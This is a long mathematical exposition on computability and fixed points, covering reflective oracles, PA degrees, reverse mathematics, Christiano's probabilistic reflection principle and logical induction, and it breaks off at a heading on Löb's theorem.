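A low set cannot compute the halting set H. If it could, H could be used to decide which programs halt with access to H, and the usual diagonal argument shows that this is impossible. The consistent guessers are the paths through a computable tree, so some consistent guesser is low and therefore does not solve the halting problem.

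We can prove a weaker conclusion without low sets, namely that no single program turns every consistent guesser into H. Suppose one did. Then any program N that consults H could be translated into one that consults a guesser instead, and N would halt exactly when its translation halts with every consistent guesser. By compactness, if the translation does halt with every consistent guesser, a finite search can confirm it. We could then use H to decide whether that search succeeds, and so whether N halts, which is again impossible.

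### Matching bounds for reflective oracles

A table for the oracle O is a function that, given any question (M, p) and any k, returns a rational number within 2⁻ᵏ of O(M, p). An oracle has many tables because many rational numbers are within that distance.

Every table for a reflective oracle has PA degree. For any program M, we look up O(M, 1/2) to within 1/4 and round it to 0 or 1 to guess M's output. If M returns 1, the exact value is 1, so the table gives at least 3/4 and we guess 1. If M returns 0, the table gives at most 1/4 and we guess 0.

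In the other direction, every PA degree computes a table for some reflective oracle. The oracles that satisfy the reflective conditions for all machines form a nonempty effectively closed subset of [0,1]ᴺ. As in the proof of the Heine-Borel theorem, we can turn this set into a computable 0-1 tree by repeated halving. The tree is infinite because the set is nonempty, and each path determines a reflective oracle.

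These two bounds do not appear in the published work on reflective oracles. The closest published result is about neutral measures, which are probability measures relative to which every infinite sequence counts as random. Leonid Levin proved in 1976 that they exist. *Independence, Relative Randomness, and PA Degrees* reports a theorem of Adam Day and Joseph Miller that every set of PA degree computes a representation of a neutral measure.

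By the low basis theorem, some reflective oracle has a low table. Leike and colleagues had already proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable, which means that a program can print approximations that converge to each answer probability, but without a bound on their error. Their program searches the tree of partial oracles from the previous section, extending the current partial oracle when a consistent extension exists and backtracking otherwise. Each level has only finitely many candidates, so the choice at each level eventually stops changing. A low table is a stronger result, because every low set is computable from the halting set and therefore limit computable.

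Other reflective oracles are far more powerful, and some solve the halting problem. To construct one, for each n, let Dₙ be a different machine that runs forever. The reflective conditions do not restrict the answers about Dₙ, so we can require the oracle to answer 1 if program n halts and 0 if it does not. The existence proof then supplies the remaining answers. Cole Wyeth and colleagues use the same method in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* to show that every probability measure on infinite sequences is computable with some reflective oracle.

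They ask whether any uncomputable measure is available with every reflective oracle. The answer is no, by an argument that is not in their paper. A table for O determines the output probabilities of every machine that always halts, so if a machine can sample a measure ν with O, every table for O computes ν. Suppose ν is uncomputable. Start with the tree of tables, and consider each program e that might compute ν from a table, one at a time. Each e must fail on some path through the current tree. Otherwise we could compute ν without a table, by running e on longer and longer sequences in the tree until all the remaining ones gave nearly the same value. If e gives a wrong value on some path, it has read only finitely many entries, and we keep only the sequences that begin with these entries. If e gives no value for some input on that path, we keep only the sequences on which it has not yet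 given a value for that input. In both cases the tree is still infinite, and e fails on all its paths. By compactness, some table is a path through all these trees, and it does not compute ν.

This is the method of the cone avoidance theorem, one of several basis theorems in *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016). That theorem states that for any uncomputable set X, every nonempty effectively closed set of 0-1 sequences has a member that does not compute X.

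### Sampling answers and computing probabilities

An agent has no table and can only call the oracle and receive random answers, but it can use these calls to find the probabilities. Let N be the machine that calls O on (M, p) and returns the answer. N returns 1 with probability O(M, p), so the agent can use O to test whether this probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and so on. Each answer halves the interval of possible values. If the probability equals the threshold, O may answer either way, but the probability is then an endpoint of both halves, so the remaining interval still contains it.

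However, two searches for the same probability can return different approximations, and some variation is unavoidable. Let L be a machine that computes an approximation v to O(L, 1/2), with an error of at most 1/3, and returns 0 if v > 1/2 and 1 otherwise. If v were the same on every run, L would always return the same digit. If that digit were 1, O(L, 1/2) would be 1, so v would be at least 2/3 and L would return 0, a contradiction. If it were 0, O(L, 1/2) would be 0, so v would be at most 1/3 and L would return 1, again a contradiction. If v varies, there is no contradiction, because O(L, 1/2) can be 1/2, with v sometimes above 1/2 and sometimes not.

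Leike and colleagues use this argument to show that no single machine decides the halting problem with every reflective oracle. Suppose O is a limit-computable reflective oracle, and some machine with access to O answers each halting question correctly with probability above 1/2. One call to O about this machine, with threshold 1/2, then gives the correct answer with certainty. Since O is limit computable, we can use correct answers about halting to find a stage after which the approximations to O(L, 1/2) move very little. This gives the same v every time, which is impossible. The proof shows that no machine can decide the halting problem with a limit-computable reflective oracle, but it doesn't rule this out for the oracle built from the machines Dₙ.

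A machine can also sample a consistent guesser by calling O once about each program, with threshold 1/2, and recording the answers. The record is always a consistent guesser, but which one depends on chance. Jockusch and Soare showed that a program using only coin tosses, without O, has probability 0 of producing a consistent guesser.

### Players who learn to predict one another

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game, start with beliefs about each other's strategies, and update them by Bayes' rule. If each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others use, a condition called a grain of truth, their play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. The condition is hard to meet for a large class of strategies, because the best response to a mixture of strategies is often more complex than any of them.

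In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one small class that works contains the strategies "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". The best response to any belief about these strategies is also in the class. But Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property.

Their solution is the class of all strategies that a machine can carry out with a fixed reflective oracle O. The class contains every computable strategy. It also contains a single prediction that is a weighted combination of all its members, because the oracle completes the output probabilities of machines that may not halt. A best response to this prediction belongs to the class too, since one call to O determines which of two actions has the higher expected reward. Wyeth and colleagues prove that players with such beliefs approach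 an approximate equilibrium in known repeated games, which the earlier paper had only suggested.

Two earlier impossibility results do not apply to this class. John Nachbar's requires, among other things, that for every randomized strategy the class contain a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomized strategy gives substantial probability. The class fails this condition because it contains a strategy that queries O in round t about what machine t is more likely to do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class differs from it in some round. Dean Foster and Peyton Young's result depends on adding a small random amount to the payoffs, so that players are almost never exactly indifferent and therefore do not randomize. In the class defined by O, the payoffs cannot be arbitrary real numbers, and O's answers about machines that do not halt can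 be chosen to make two actions exactly equal in value.

Learning is harder if the players do not know the game. Suppose two players repeat Matching Pennies without knowing which game it is. Player 1 plays heads, heads, tails over and over, and player 2 always plays heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds. Each player could do better by changing strategy, but neither ever will if both give high enough probability to the hypothesis that any deviation leads to a reward of 0 forever.

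Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, and picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players do this, then for every ε > 0 the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best response tends to 1. With a limit-computable oracle, the strategies are limit computable too.

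Wyeth and colleagues extend these results to machines that output more than two symbols. For each machine, their oracle has a cut-off for every symbol, at which its answers change from 1 to 0, and the cut-offs must add up to 1. In a typed version, the cut-offs for actions must add up to 1, and so must the cut-offs for observations, so that agents and environments can use the same oracle. All the results assume that every player has the same oracle, which the paper concedes is hard to justify for people.

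### A predictor among its own hypotheses

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits by averaging many hypotheses, giving more weight to those with short descriptions. No program can list exactly the computable probability measures, so the standard version averages over a larger class of defective measures, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. Its forecasts are only limit computable. Giving the machines an ordinary oracle does not help, because the new predictor is again too complex for them to compute.

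With a reflective oracle, the predictor ξ can be one of its own hypotheses. It satisfies

ξ(x) ≥ 2⁻ᴷ ν(x)

for every finite sequence x and every hypothesis ν in the class, where K is the length of the shortest description of ν. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses this to study sequences that are only partly predictable.

Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Let ν be the hypothesis that uses this rule to predict the even bits and copies ξ's forecasts for the odd bits. It belongs to the class because a machine can obtain ξ's forecasts from the oracle. The two hypotheses differ only on the even bits, where ν gives the correct bit probability 1. By the inequality, the product of the probabilities ξ gives to the correct even bits is therefore at least 2⁻ᴷ. If K is 100, ξ gives the correct even bit a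 probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, and its forecasts for these bits converge to certainty. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that the standard predictor can fail on such a sequence if the odd bits depend on its forecasts, although a normalized version succeeds.

Kusum proves similar results for rules that give only probabilities or ranges of probabilities. The forecasts are also calibrated on every sequence. For example, if ξ keeps giving forecasts between 0.6 and 0.7, the share of 1s among the bits with those forecasts eventually comes arbitrarily close to that range, provided that forecasts near its ends are given less weight. Otherwise, a hypothesis that shifted ξ's forecasts slightly in the right direction would outperform ξ by more than the inequality allows.

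The inequality alone does not guarantee that one can recover ν from ξ's forecasts, so Kusum constructs a second predictor from which one can recover every hypothesis in the class. Let q₁, q₂, q₃, … list the next-bit probabilities that each hypothesis gives after each possible history. When the history is exactly n − 1 ones followed by a zero, the new predictor's forecast for the next bit is (1 + qₙ)/3. Otherwise it agrees with ξ. This changes at most one forecast along any sequence, so it lowers the probability of any finite sequence by at most a factor of 3. One can work out every qₙ from the new predictor's forecasts. Some of the qₙ come from machines that simply run an ordinary program, and rounding these gives consistent guesses. The new predictor's forecasts therefore have PA degree, as do the oracle's tables.

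### From reflective oracles back to Brouwer's theorem

An argument posted online in 2017 derives Brouwer's theorem from the existence of reflective oracles. Its main lemma turns any machine M that uses the oracle O into a machine τ(M) that halts with probability 1 and returns 0 and 1 each with at least the probability that M does.

Suppose O has a single cut-off q for each machine M, so that it answers 1 at thresholds below q and 0 at thresholds above q. The fixed points of the correspondence F in the previous section have this property. The machine τ(M) tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, on the kth toss. It then finds the first k binary digits of q by repeated halving and returns the kth. Since k has probability 2⁻ᵏ, the probability of returning 1 is the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over all k for which the kth digit is 1, which is q. The reflective conditions on q ensure that τ(M) returns 0 and 1 each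 at least as often as M does. If M always halts, τ(M) has the same output probabilities as M.

No ordinary oracle can do this for the programs that use it. If a program using A could extend every partial function computable from A, then A would have PA degree relative to itself, and *Computability for the absolute Galois group of ℚ* (2023) notes that no set does. A reflective oracle is an exception because the output of τ(M) can be random. *Bad Oracles in Higher Computability and Randomness* (Bienvenu, Greenberg and Monin, 2019) mentions unpublished work by Joseph Miller and Mariya Soskova on another exception, the "self-PA" degrees that exist among the enumeration degrees, which compare sets by what one can list from an arbitrary listing of their members.

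Now number the machines M₀, M₁, M₂, …, and let f(i, n) be the probability that τ(Mᵢ) returns 1 on input n. Let h be a continuous map from [0,1] to itself that machines can compute. A machine can approximate f(n, n) with the oracle and then return 1 with probability h(f(n, n)). This machine always halts, so if it is number i, then f(i, n) = h(f(n, n)) for every n. Setting n = i gives

f(i, i) = h(f(i, i)),

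so f(i, i) is a fixed point of h. For ordinary programs with outputs 0 and 1, the same diagonal step with h(y) = 1 − y leads to a contradiction. Here it only leads to a probability of 1/2. For a map of the square, one uses two machines, one for each coordinate, and both approximate the same pair of probabilities. If h is not computable, the machines need a set A that codes h, so the oracle must be reflective for machines that can consult A.

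This argument would be circular as a proof of Brouwer's theorem, because Kakutani's theorem was needed to prove that the oracle exists. It can still serve as a reversal in reverse mathematics if every step works in RCA0.

The posted proof needs one change, because it codes h by a record of which closed rectangles h maps into which closed intervals. Confirming an entry requires checking every point of a rectangle, so RCA0 does not in general prove that the record exists. The machines can instead search the list of pairs of balls that codes h in second-order arithmetic.

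It is also less obvious in RCA0 that the machines halt with probability 1. Without weak König's lemma, the unfinished runs of a machine might form an infinite tree even if every run ends. This can't happen here because each machine has a single cut-off. Let x be the point whose coordinates are the two machines' cut-offs, which we can compute in RCA0 from O's answer probabilities. Every search for x produces boxes that contain x, whatever random answers the oracle gives. Since h has a value at x, the list contains an input ball around x with an output ball as small as we need, and every sufficiently small box containing x fits inside this input ball. The length of the search therefore has one bound that holds for all runs. The machines then return 1 with probabilities given by the coordinates of h(x). Because the machines halt with probability 1, these probabilities must equal their cut-offs,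 so h(x) = x.

RCA0 therefore proves that if every set A has a reflective oracle with single cut-offs for machines that consult A, then Brouwer's theorem for the square and weak König's lemma both hold. Since WKL0 proves that these oracles exist, their existence is equivalent to weak König's lemma over RCA0. The earlier proof of the reversal, which used the machines M_σ, is shorter and does not need single cut-offs, but the diagonal argument obtains Brouwer's fixed point directly from the oracle.

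The statement has to cover every set A, because RCA0 plus a reflective oracle for ordinary machines does not prove weak König's lemma. Let D be a table for such an oracle, and take the universe that has the ordinary natural numbers and only the sets computable from D. This universe satisfies RCA0 and contains the oracle. It also contains the version of Kleene's tree for programs that can query D, but none of that tree's infinite paths, so weak König's lemma is false there.

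### A computable oracle for limited machines

To make the oracle computable, one can require it to be accurate only about machines that run for a limited time. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* explains why a time limit on each question is not enough. A machine that runs out of time while simulating a long computation can ask the oracle about a copy of itself with an exponentially larger time limit. Writing down the larger number takes little time, and the copy can do the same if it runs out of time. The oracle would then have to predict the output of every program that halts, however long it runs.

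The proposed remedy is to apply a single bound to the whole chain of calls. Every machine that the first machine asks about, directly or indirectly, must keep its running time and the length of its questions within the first machine's bound. If a machine exceeds the bound, the oracle can answer anything. As a result, only finitely many questions matter for each bound.

According to a comment on the proposal, its existence proof is not rigorous. The finite game from the previous section can fill this gap for any fixed bound. There are finitely many questions, and a time-limited machine can make only a limited number of calls. If we stop every machine that breaks the rule, a Nash equilibrium of the game gives the oracle's answers. The payoffs are rational, so a program can find one.

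The limited oracle can still answer any NP question, which has the form "is there a string that passes this quick test?" A machine picks a string at random and tests it, and a single call to the oracle determines whether the machine's probability of success is above 0. The oracle also lets many machines share a long computation that needs little memory. Each machine runs a few steps and uses the oracle to determine what the next one returns.

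In exchange, the oracle no longer predicts every agent that uses it. Its answers about an agent that exceeds the bound can be wrong, even if that agent always halts. The machines it need not predict must include any deterministic program that computes its answer probabilities. If such a program could finish within the bound with enough time left for one comparison, the machine L could use it to do the opposite of what the oracle predicted, and the earlier contradiction would return.

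## When is an approximate fixed point enough?

The time-limited oracle is computable because only finitely many of its answers matter for each bound. A reasoner that assigns probabilities to all mathematical sentences has no such limit, and some of those sentences are about the probabilities themselves. Two constructions handle this with fixed point theorems. The first uses a single assignment of probabilities that describes itself, which requires an exact fixed point that no program can compute. The second, called logical induction, changes the probabilities from day to day and requires only an approximate fixed point each day.

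### Tarski's theorem and a way around it

A language that can express arithmetic can refer to its own sentences by coding each sentence φ as a number 'φ'. Tarski's theorem states that no formula True(x) of such a language defines truth for all of its sentences, so φ ↔ True('φ') fails for some φ. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) notes that this follows easily from the fixed-point lemma. The lemma states that every formula A(x) has a sentence G for which arithmetic proves G ↔ A('G'). Logicians call G a fixed point of A(x). If True(x) did define truth, then taking A(x) to be "x is not true" would give a sentence G that is true exactly when it is not true.

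Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They developed the idea at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

The construction starts from a consistent theory T that includes some arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. It adds a new function symbol P to the language and looks for an assignment that gives every sentence of the larger language a probability. In what follows, P(φ) is the actual probability of φ, and P('φ') is the expression for it inside a sentence. The assignment must be coherent, which means that P(φ) is the chance that φ belongs to a complete consistent theory picked at random from some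 distribution. It must also satisfy the reflection principle: for every sentence φ and all rationals a and b,

a < P(φ) < b implies P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* illustrates the principle with a sentence G that is true exactly when P('G') < 0.3. If P(G) were below 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to P('G') < 0.3, and therefore to G. If P(G) were above 0.3, P would assign probability 0 to G for a similar reason. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) = 0.3. P then assigns probability 1 to the claim that P('G') lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but only 0.3 to the claim that P('G') < 0.3.

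The inequalities must be strict. If the principle also held with ≤, we could set a = b = 0.3. The assignment would then give probability 1 to P('G') being exactly 0.3, which implies that G is false, so P(G) would be 0 rather than 0.3. Campbell-Moore (2016) discusses this conflict between exact introspection and the laws of probability in *Self-Referential Probability*. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that adding "whatever has probability 1 certainly has probability 1" makes even a weak set of axioms inconsistent.

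The reflection principle avoids this, but it allows the assignment to be very slightly wrong about its own probabilities. Let λ be a sentence that is true exactly when P('λ') < 1. If P(λ) were below 1, the principle would give probability 1 to P('λ') < 1, and hence to λ, which is a contradiction. So P(λ) is 1, and the equivalent statement P('λ') < 1 also has probability 1. By the reflection principle, so do P('λ') > 0.9, P('λ') > 0.99 and so on. In every theory to which the assignment gives any weight, P('λ') therefore falls short of 1 by an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive integer n.

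Other approaches give up a single, final probability assignment. Campbell-Moore's semantics include one that assigns probability intervals, one that uses sets of probability functions, and one that keeps revising the probabilities without ever settling.

### The existence proof

Let A be the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every theorem of T. There are countably many sentences, so A is a closed convex subset of [0,1]ᴺ. For each Q in A, let F(Q) be the set of assignments in A that describe Q correctly, meaning that they give probability 1 to a < P('φ') < b whenever a < Q(φ) < b. An assignment Q in A satisfies the reflection principle exactly when it is a fixed point of F, meaning that Q ∈ F(Q).

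F(Q) is convex because an average of two assignments that are both certain of a sentence is certain of it too. It is also nonempty. Its members must be certain of a set of sentences of the form a < P('φ') < b. Any finite subset mentions only finitely many φ, and for each of these we can choose a rational number inside all the required intervals. If we define P by a finite table of these numbers, every sentence in the subset becomes provable in T, so the subset is consistent with T. Since every finite subset is consistent with T, so is the whole set. Some complete consistent theory therefore contains the whole set, and the assignment that gives that theory's sentences probability 1 and all others probability 0 is in F(Q).

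The draft does not allow the axioms of T to mention P, which rules out, for example, induction for properties defined using P. Such induction axioms are harmless in Peano arithmetic, because replacing P with the finite table turns them into ordinary induction axioms.

The graph of F is closed because the inequalities are strict. Suppose Qₙ converges to Q, Rₙ converges to R, and each Rₙ is in F(Qₙ). If a < Q(φ) < b, then a < Qₙ(φ) < b for all large n, so these Rₙ assign probability 1 to a < P('φ') < b, and so does their limit R. With ≤ in place of <, this step would fail, since Qₙ(φ) could approach a from below. Because the graph is closed, Ky Fan's theorem gives a fixed point.

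### Why weak König's lemma is enough

Readers of Yudkowsky's post asked whether the proof depends on the axiom of choice, since the general theorem that products of compact spaces are compact does. One of them replied that for [0,1]ᴺ the textbook proof of the Bolzano-Weierstrass theorem is enough, but that proof needs ACA0. The compactness scheme from the section on Kakutani's theorem does better, because the assignments we want form an effectively closed set. They are the points of [0,1]ᴺ that satisfy the following conditions for all sentences φ and ψ and all rationals a < b:

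- P(φ) = 1 if T proves φ, and P(φ) = P(ψ) if T proves φ ↔ ψ.
- P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ).
- P(φ) ≤ a, or P(φ) ≥ b, or P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

A finite computation can detect any violation of these conditions. For the last condition, it has to confirm that P(φ) is above a, that P(φ) is below b, and that a third number is below 1. Sufficiently good approximations are enough to confirm all three. If the reflection principle used ≤, there could be a violation with P(φ) exactly equal to a, which no approximation can confirm. The strict inequalities therefore make the conditions effectively closed, in addition to keeping the liar sentence from causing a contradiction.

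It remains to show in WKL0 that a coherent assignment can satisfy any finite number of the reflection conditions. Suppose these conditions concern the sentences φ₁, …, φₘ. For each point x of [0,1]ᵐ, consider the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to T and to every sentence a < P('φᵢ') < b that appears in these conditions and has a < xᵢ < b. Let H(x) be the set of lists of probabilities that such assignments give to φ₁, …, φₘ. The sets H(x) are nonempty and convex, as before. If no such assignment exists for a given x and list, then by the Heine-Borel property finitely many excluded balls suffice to show this, so one can list balls that cover everything outside the graph of H. By Kakutani's theorem, some x belongs to H(x), and a corresponding assignment satisfies the chosen conditions. By the scheme, some assignment satisfies all the reflection conditions. WKL0 therefore proves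 that every consistent T has a reflective assignment.

The proof of the converse uses only coherence. We work in RCA0, assume that every consistent theory of this kind has a coherent assignment, and let U be an infinite tree of finite 0-1 sequences. RCA0 proves that EFA is consistent. We extend EFA with a symbol for an unknown 0-1 sequence r and, for every finite σ outside U, the axiom "r does not begin with σ". Any finite number of these axioms hold if r begins with a long enough member of U, so the extended theory is consistent. Its coherent assignment gives probability 0 to r beginning with any σ outside U. We can therefore find a path through U by adding one digit at a time, each chosen to keep more than a quarter of the current probability, as in the reversal for games with infinitely many actions.

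The same method turns a coherent assignment for Peano arithmetic into a complete consistent extension of it, so every such assignment has PA degree and no program can compute it. Loosening the reflection principle would not make one computable because, according to a reply to a reader's question on the post, no computable function gives more than 1/2 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and less than 1/2 to every sentence it refutes.

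### What the reflection principle leaves out

An assignment that satisfies the reflection principle must give probability 0 to the sentence that it does. Let C be the sentence "P is coherent, is certain of the theorems of T, and satisfies the reflection principle for all φ, a and b". Assume C, and suppose that P('λ') < 1. Then P is certain of the sentence "P('λ') < 1", which is equivalent to λ, so P('λ') = 1, a contradiction. So C implies that P('λ') = 1, and hence that λ is false. But P(λ) = 1, so P(C) = 0. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* presents a result of this kind, and explains that the result blocked a plan to strengthen the assignment by repeatedly conditioning on its own reflection principle.

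A weaker version of the plan allows a small error ε. For any particular φ, a and b, the assignment gives probability 1 to the statement that if a < P('φ') < b, then the sentence "a − ε < P('φ') < b + ε" has probability above 1 − ε. This follows from applying the reflection principle twice. But in the comments on the post, one participant recalled that Christiano had a proof that, when ε is small, no assignment can give probability 1 to the single statement that this holds for all φ, a and b. Another sketched how such a proof might go, and left the details for someone to check.

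The infinitesimals can also mislead an agent that uses the assignment to make decisions. In an example from the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, G is true exactly when P('G') < 0.1, so it has probability 0.1. Action A has a payoff of 10 if G is false and 0 if it is true, and action B always has a payoff of 5. The expected payoff of A is 9, but the agent may still choose B. If the assignment gives probability 1 to the agent choosing B, the probability of A inside the language can be an infinitesimal. The probability of G given A is then a ratio of two infinitesimals, which the reflection principle does not restrict. If this ratio exceeds 1/2, the expected payoff calculated for A is lower than that for B. One commenter suggests putting each action into the payoff formula without conditioning on it, and notes that players who choose this way reach a Nash equilibrium.

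Agents who only care whether something ever happens face a different problem. Suppose each of infinitely many agents, one per day, can press a button or leave it to the next, and all of them want it pressed eventually. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* points out that a reflective oracle can answer that someone will press the button even if nobody ever does. A machine that waits for the button never halts if nobody presses it, so the oracle's answer about it is unrestricted. Christiano's logic has a similar flaw. A comment on the post attributes the problem to agents endlessly passing on responsibility, and suggests that agents who value an earlier press more than a later one would probably avoid it.

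### Logical induction: prices instead of a fixed assignment

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the search for one perfect assignment with a reasoner that states a probability for each sentence every day and revises it as a slow process of deduction produces new theorems. The paper treats these probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ pays 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and anyone can buy or sell shares at the day's price.

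Each day, a trader buys or sells shares in sentences, in amounts that depend on the prices up to and including that day's. The amounts must be continuous functions of these prices, built from prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication, maxima and a form of division that avoids small denominators. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some truth assignment that is consistent, by propositional logic, with the theorems known so far. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy exploits.

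The prices depend on the trades, and the trades depend on the prices. Suppose first that there is only one trader, who trades in m sentences today and buys t(φ) shares of φ when the prices are v (a negative number means selling). Garrabrant and colleagues define a map that changes each price v(φ) to

max(0, min(1, v(φ) + t(φ))).

The map adds a number of shares to a price, which makes little economic sense, but it is a continuous map of the cube [0,1]ᵐ to itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. If the trader buys φ at the fixed point, v(φ) must be 1, because otherwise the map would change it, and the trader cannot profit from a share that costs 1 dollar. If the trader sells φ, the price must be 0. So the trader gains nothing, whichever sentences are true.

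Continuity is needed here for the same reason as in Kakutani's theorem. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its price today is below 0.5. A trader who could buy χ at every price below 0.5 and sell it at every other price would profit at any price.

### A market with one sentence

The exact prices may be irrational, as in a market where one trader buys 1/2 − p² shares of a single sentence φ at price p. The only fixed point is p = 1/√2, about 0.70711. At a slightly lower price, the trader still buys a small fraction of a share and makes a small profit if φ is true.

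Garrabrant and colleagues therefore let the trader gain up to 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. The table shows how well a few rational prices meet this limit.

| Price p | Shares bought | Gain if φ is true | Gain if φ is false | Close enough until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.003 | −0.007 | day 8 |
| 0.707 | 0.000151 | 0.000044 | −0.000107 | day 14 |
| 0.7071 | 0.0000096 | 0.0000028 | −0.0000068 | day 18 |

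On day 12, for example, the limit is about 0.000244, so 0.707 is easily close enough. The trader's gains over all days add up to less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1 dollar, so the trader does not exploit the market. The limit has to shrink because a trader who could safely gain one cent every day would eventually gain any amount.

A program can find suitable prices for any number of sentences by trying lists of rational prices one at a time. For each list, it computes the trader's gain under each of the finitely many combinations of truth values, and it stops when no gain exceeds 2⁻ⁿ. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's theorem only to show that the search ends. The largest possible gain varies continuously with the prices and is at most 0 at the fixed point, so it is below 2⁻ⁿ at all rational prices close enough to the fixed point.

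An approximate fixed point is also enough to keep the trader's possible gain below 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose the map moves each of the m prices by less than ε, and the trader never buys or sells more than B shares of a sentence, where B ≥ 1. If the trader buys t shares of φ at price v, then either v + t ≤ 1, so t is below ε, or the map raises the price to 1, so 1 − v is below ε. In both cases the possible gain t(1 − v) is below Bε. Selling works the same way, so the total gain is below mBε, which equals 2⁻ⁿ if we choose ε = 2⁻ⁿ/(mB). We can compute B and a modulus of uniform continuity from the trader's formula, so Sperner's lemma provides the prices. RCA0 therefore proves that the search for them always ends, without weak König's lemma.

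### From one trader to all of them

The market must not be exploitable by any polynomial-time trader. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore combine all such traders into a single firm and set each day's prices so that the firm cannot exploit the market.

For each trader k and each budget of b dollars, *Logical Induction* scales down the trader's orders whenever some possible outcome would bring its total losses above b dollars. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so a large enough budget never changes its orders. A single trading firm then combines the orders of every trader at every budget, multiplying those of trader k with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. On day n only the first n traders are active, and budgets above a certain size have no effect, so a program can add up all the orders.

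If some trader exploited the market, its share of the firm's gains would grow without limit. The others together could lose at most 2 dollars, the sum of b·2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b. The firm's possible gains would therefore also grow without limit, but the prices keep them below 1 dollar.

### Self-description with errors that shrink

A logical inductor can assign probabilities to sentences about its own prices. For each day n, let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these prices converge to 0.8. The price on any day is a rational number, so χₙ is either true or false, and anyone who computes the price can tell which. But the price comes so close to 0.8 that traders with continuous strategies cannot profit from the difference.

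The introspection theorem for logical inductors resembles the reflection principle. Suppose a polynomial-time program lists sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, and let δₙ be a computable margin that shrinks to 0. If the price of φₙ on day n lies between a + δₙ and b − δₙ, then on the same day the sentence "the price of φₙ is between a and b" has a price above 1 − εₙ, where εₙ also shrinks to 0. Christiano's assignment gives such statements probability 1 and is off only by infinitesimals, whereas a logical inductor makes ordinary real-valued errors that shrink to 0 over time.

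The price of each sentence converges, and the limits form a coherent assignment that gives probability 1 to every theorem. For Peano arithmetic, a program can compute each day's prices, but no program can compute the limit, because it has PA degree. So no program can tell in general how far today's prices are from their limits. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence bounds are poor and call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical.

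### A test for other constructions

We can test whether approximate fixed points are enough for a construction by asking whether its guarantee survives a small error at each step and whether each step involves only finitely many conditions. Logical induction meets both requirements, because its daily errors add up to less than a dollar and each day's prices have to withstand only finitely many trades. A search through rational numbers then finds prices that are close enough to a fixed point.

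Allowing error does not by itself guarantee computability. A function that gives more than 1/2 to every theorem and less than 1/2 to every refutable sentence can be off by almost 1/2 on each of them, but it has to meet infinitely many conditions at once, and it is uncomputable. Similarly, a table for a reflective oracle accurate only to within 1/4 already has PA degree.

An exact solution may be uncomputable even when there are only finitely many unknowns. Baigger's map has only two coordinates, but no program can compute any of its fixed points. Exact solutions are computable in some special cases, such as finite games and maps with a single fixed point.

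One could try to make Christiano's construction computable with a program that, on day n, searches for rational probabilities that satisfy the first n conditions to within 2⁻ⁿ. It would always find some, because a reflective assignment exists and rational numbers come arbitrarily close to it. But the probability of a sentence could jump back and forth forever between the values that different reflective assignments give it. In logical induction, traders prevent this. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could exploit the market by repeatedly buying low and selling high.

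## Can a system in weak arithmetic trust its own proofs?

A theory as weak as EFA can verify any particular proof from its own axioms and also prove its conclusion. But if a consistent theory contains EFA and a program can list its axioms, the theory can't prove that all its proofs have true conclusions. This limit comes from the other kind of fixed point, a sentence that refers to its own provability. The limit matters for any agent that has to prove a successor safe before switching it on.

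### Fixed points that are sentences

The diagonal lemma, which the previous section called the fixed-point lemma, states that every formula A(x) has a sentence G for which the theory proves G ↔ A('G'). To prove it, let d be the function that takes the code of a formula B(x) and returns the code of B('B'), which is the formula with its own code in place of x. A program can compute d by rearranging symbols, so the theory has a formula D(x, y) such that whenever d(n) = m, the theory proves that m is the only y with D(n, y).

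Let B(x) be the formula ∃y (D(x, y) ∧ A(y)), which means "d(x) has the property A", and let G be the sentence B('B'). By the definition of d, d('B') = 'G'. The theory therefore proves that G is true exactly when 'G' has the property A.

This proof uses no limits or infinite sets, and a program can write out G. Pakhomov notes in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) that the lemma already holds in Robinson's R. This theory is even weaker than Q and consists of little more than facts about particular numbers, such as 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 ≠ 3. By contrast, Brouwer's theorem for the square needs weak König's lemma.

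### Löb's theorem

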